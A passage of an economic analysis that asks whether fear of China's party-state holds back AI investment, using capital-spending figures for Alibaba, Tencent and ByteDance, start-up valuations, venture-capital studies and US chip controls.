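These companies' capital spending, the money they put into lasting assets, now goes mainly to data centres and chips. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. According to ChinaTalk, this was more than all its capital spending from 2015 to 2024, so Alibaba must have averaged less than 38 billion yuan a year across the boom before the crackdown, the crackdown itself and the start of the recovery. The total does not show whether spending dipped between 2020 and 2022. But in the six months to September 2026 Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan, at least three times its old yearly average.

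The table shows how quickly the three companies have raised their spending. Alibaba's latest figures come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and Tencent's from Yicai Global (2026), *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. The figures for a year earlier come from 东方财富网 (2026), *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, and 金融界 (2026), *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增*.

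ByteDance does not publish accounts. 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026) relays reports that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports a net profit of $20 billion, and 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts the net margin at about 16.7%. Revenue for the half-year must therefore have been about $120 billion, or $240 billion for 2026 if the second half is similar.

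| Firm | Earlier capital spending | Share of revenue | Latest capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 31.5 billion yuan (third quarter of 2025) | about 13% | 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 19% |
| Tencent | 13.0 billion yuan (third quarter of 2025) | about 7% | 81.4 billion yuan, or $12.2 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 39% |
| ByteDance | less than $35 billion (2025) | below 19% | up to $70 billion (2026) | about 29% |

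Tencent and Alibaba are spending more cash than their operations generate, so they are not holding back money they could easily spend. In the third quarter, free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was minus 69.1 billion yuan at Tencent and minus 34.5 billion at Alibaba. Tencent's was negative only because it chose to pay in advance for computing power. Alibaba also sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August 2026 to pay for AI. Investors were less enthusiastic than managers, and both companies' shares fell sharply on November 19. Shareholders who doubt that AI will be profitable could restrain spending more than officials do.

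Computing capacity has grown more slowly than these sums suggest. Alibaba attributed its increase partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases. Tencent's managers said its payments in the second and third quarters were abnormally high, but they expected spending to stay near its peak through 2027.

ByteDance's lenders also seem to worry little about the party-state. The company sought to borrow $20 billion in 2026 and raised the loan to $29.6 billion because banks were eager to lend. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the deal. The initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark, down from 0.85 on ByteDance's previous offshore loan. If the banks had expected officials to cripple the company, they would have charged more or refused to lend. But banks take less political risk than shareholders, because a firm must repay its loans before its owners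 receive anything.

Officials probably influence what ByteDance buys more than how much it spends. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that the company was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to.

### The gap with American firms

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend up to $725 billion in total in 2026, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). If Tencent and Alibaba kept up their third-quarter rate for a year and ByteDance spent the full $70 billion, the three would spend about $150 billion, a fifth of the American total. That is an average of about $50 billion per firm, compared with up to $181 billion per American firm.

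The spending gap is much smaller relative to revenue. At current rates, the three Chinese firms take in about $525 billion a year and would spend around 28% of it. The four American firms would need about $2.6 trillion in revenue for $725 billion to be the same share. Their published accounts show well under $2 trillion for 2025, so they are probably spending a larger share than the Chinese firms. But most of the dollar gap exists because the American firms are bigger, and fear could explain at most part of the rest.

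The gap was wider in early 2025. Alibaba planned to spend an average of $17.5 billion a year over three years, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The sceptic in ChinaTalk concluded that China lacked belief in AGI but did not lack chips. ByteDance's plans for 2026 suggest that conclusion is out of date, at least for the largest platforms.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Younger labs have less revenue than the platforms and depend on investors, so fear of the state should affect them more. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong, which required the securities regulator to accept their filings. On June 17, 2026, Zhipu's market value was $95 billion and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. In September, Zhipu began raising another $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds.

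Moonshot stayed private and still raised money repeatedly. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, reported that it raised $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion. By May it was seeking another $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and in June Jiang put its value at $30 billion.

In early 2025, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued at more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors to set a price. Moonshot's value therefore rose at least ninefold in little more than a year. During that time, officials gave up no important power over AI labs, and they added travel limits and restrictions on American money, so reduced fear of the state is unlikely to explain the rise.

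Growing belief in the technology is a better explanation. In 2024, Allen Zhu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional". By February 2025, he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

Investors also knew about the political risk when they bought. Zhipu warned in its listing documents that regulators might not always find it in compliance and that the consequences could be significant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Such warnings are routine, so this one does not show that Zhipu was especially afraid.

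Like DeepSeek's rounds, these cases are weaker evidence about labs without official support. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and Lazarus wrote that state-backed capital anchored some of the sector's biggest rounds. If a lab that officials disliked found no investors, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### Venture investment and new firms after the crackdown

Rong and colleagues have the best evidence that the crackdown deterred investment. They studied the antitrust guidelines for platforms that China introduced on February 7, 2021, using data on 168 industries from 2020 to 2022. They compared the 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD, Meituan and Didi had been heavily involved before the guidelines to the other 127.

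Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose both groups had 100 investments a month before the guidelines. Under the estimated effect, the exposed group would then have about 77 if the comparison group stayed at 100, or about 93 if the comparison group grew to 120. The method removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as an economy-wide slowdown.

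Rong and colleagues found that monthly investments fell 22.66% in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell 17.37%. Seed and other early funding accounted for most of the drop in investments. Investors did not appear to be moving their money abroad. New firms in the exposed industries also became less like the big platforms, perhaps because their founders wanted to avoid scrutiny. Rong and colleagues counted deals and firms, not research results, so this change is their closest evidence on innovation.

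Three features of the study limit what it can show about AGI:

- The platforms were themselves large investors in start-ups and buyers of them. If the guidelines made them buy less, start-ups would lose money even if nobody was afraid.
- Some investors may have moved to the comparison industries. If both groups began with 100 deals and 10 moved across, the exposed group would have 90 and the other 110. The exposed group would look 18% worse off, although the total had not changed.
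- The study covers start-ups near consumer platforms before ChatGPT appeared. AI labs a few years later had different products and much more official support.

If the crackdown pushed money out of shopping and delivery and into technology that the leadership favours, it may have increased investment in AI.

Data rules can also reduce investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) uses the same type of comparison to study the law, which China passed in 2016 and began to enforce in 2017, and finds a significant and sizeable fall in venture investment. Some of that fall could reflect the cost of complying with the law, which investors can estimate fairly well, rather than fear of arbitrary treatment.

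The trade war with the United States also reduced investment, starting before the crackdown. Chen, Gong and Li (2022) found in *Coming to the Rescue* that independent venture funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the trade war, partly because they were less likely to sell their stakes successfully. Government funds did not cut back. Anyone who simply compares investment before and after 2020 would wrongly attribute some of this decline to the crackdown.

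Investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021, the main year of the crackdown. PitchBook, a data company cited by Lazarus, counted $23.3 billion of deals that year and only about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. Investors may have agreed to some of the 2021 deals before they understood how far the crackdown would go. But fear of the crackdown cannot easily explain why totals stayed low in 2024, two years after officials began to ease off. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 came to about $23 billion, roughly as much as the whole sector raised in 2021.

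Singer and Sheehan noted that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in the first quarter of 2025, even as DeepSeek made its breakthrough and Xi held his symposium. They attributed the drop to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, so on their account fear of the state was one cause among several.

### The state's growing share of venture capital

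Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook. They also supply most of the new money in venture funds. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, put the state's share of new contributions at 82% in 2024. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* puts the share for private equity above 90% in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier. The two sources probably cover different funds, so their figures do not show that the state's share fell between 2022 and 2024.

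The state's share of funding can rise without the state contributing more money. If private investors and the state each contribute 50 billion yuan one year, and the next year private investors contribute only 11 billion while the state contributes the same amount, the state's share rises from 50% to 82%. Something like this had happened by 2024, when venture fundraising in China was at its lowest in almost a decade.

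The state's role in venture capital was already growing before the crackdown. According to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, government venture capital surged after 2014, when it began to grow faster than private venture capital. The crackdown may have sped up this change by driving private investors away.

The public money comes with conditions that could discourage AGI projects even if nobody feared a crackdown. Wang found that national funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for a return but invest through local governments and private fund managers who want results much sooner. Local officials change posts every three to five years and often require a company to invest in their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target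 such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of these cases, the founder is personally liable.

A founder who takes 100 million yuan on those terms for research that may need ten years could owe the whole sum plus interest if the company has not listed after five. When founders could not pay, some investors have had them put on a national debtor blacklist. These risks give founders good reason to choose a product that will sell soon. Liang Wenfeng could turn down such terms because he had his own money and more willing investors than he needed.

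Public money may also crowd out other companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a study comparing Chinese cities that put public money into venture investment with cities that do not. It includes a warning that government funds could help a few chosen firms while discouraging entrepreneurs in less favoured industries, who would expect little funding. In AI, the leadership's favour mostly has the opposite effect, attracting more companies than the market can support. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total.

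### Chips, revenue and the loss of foreign investors

American chip controls are the clearest limit on the biggest projects in late 2026. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had used such centres abroad to get round earlier limits. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power that all Chinese firms could rent or build overseas, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release.

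Alibaba may cut its long-term targets for computing capacity and its total investment plan. Eddie Wu attributed this to changes around the world in policies on computing power, and also mentioned the new export controls. A Chinese executive would be unlikely to blame the party-state in public even if it were responsible. But Tencent described a similar problem, and the new American rule is public.

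In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Huawei has as much official favour as any private Chinese company, and it spoke at Xi's 2025 symposium. If even Huawei's site is this far behind, fear of the party-state is unlikely to be the main reason China's AI data centres lag.

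Chip shortages explain less about earlier years. Singer and Sheehan judged that the first American controls, in October 2022, had a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. ChinaTalk's sceptic estimated that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them over many small clusters. Wang found that many data centres have run at only 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023. Local governments all wanted their own projects, so chips sat idle in some places while leading labs were short of them. This failure of state planning did not make private investors afraid.

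Low revenue also holds back spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's AI labs and apps brought in 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba can cover such losses from its shopping and cloud businesses, but a start-up has to find new investors. American labs have richer customers and can also sell in Chinese labs' main foreign markets, so their backers can expect to recover more of the cost.

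It is harder to tell how much fear contributed to the loss of foreign investors. Wang reported that foreigners took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and only about 20% in 2023. Dollar funds made up nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI caused part of this decline, and many firms withdrew before the restrictions took effect. But the Didi case had also given foreigners good reason to worry about Chinese regulators. Since April 2026, some leading labs have reportedly needed Beijing's approval to accept American money. Such a requirement reduces investment directly, even if neither the lab nor the investor fears the state.

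Chips and revenue together explain most of the difference between the largest Chinese projects and American ones in 2026. The case that fear of the state deters investment is stronger for small firms and for the years just after 2020, when investors had seen several companies lose much of their value and there was no AI boom to attract them back.

### How to isolate the effect of fear

The best test would apply the difference-in-differences method to AI spending, using a firm that the crackdown hit and a similar one that it left alone. Suppose both spent 5% of their revenue on AI before the crackdown. Several years later the first spends 20% and the second 25%. The estimated effect is then:

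(20% − 5%) − (25% − 5%) = −5% of revenue

The crackdown would have reduced the first firm's AI investment by an amount equal to 5% of its revenue, even though its spending had quadrupled. Rapid growth in spending at Alibaba and Tencent therefore does not settle whether fear of the state holds back investment. The comparison would still have to account for money the firm lost in the crackdown, such as the proceeds of Ant's cancelled share sale.

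The crackdown affected nearly all of the largest platforms, so none of them is a good comparison firm. Huawei and Xiaomi escaped most of it, but they sell mainly hardware. Huawei also makes its own AI chips, so chip controls affect it differently.

Researchers could instead compare firms that suffered more with firms that suffered less. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for breaking competition law, and it lost most of the value of its stake in Ant, while Tencent faced no comparable penalty. If fear lasted, Alibaba should now be more cautious than Tencent. In the third quarter of 2025, Alibaba spent about twice as large a share of its revenue on capital investment as Tencent did. A year later, Tencent's share was twice Alibaba's. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but lasting fear would not produce this pattern.

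The CAC's inquiry of September 2026 allows another comparison, because it concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the seven labs that Anthropic had accused. All seven face the same American chip controls and sell to many of the same customers. If investigations frighten labs or their backers, DeepSeek and Moonshot should hire, borrow and build less over the next year than the other five. DeepSeek's October funding round is early evidence against this, but DeepSeek has unusual official support, so Moonshot's next round will be more informative.

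A single well-documented case could also be strong evidence of fear, for example if a lab had the cash and a willing chip supplier but cancelled its order after a summons from regulators.
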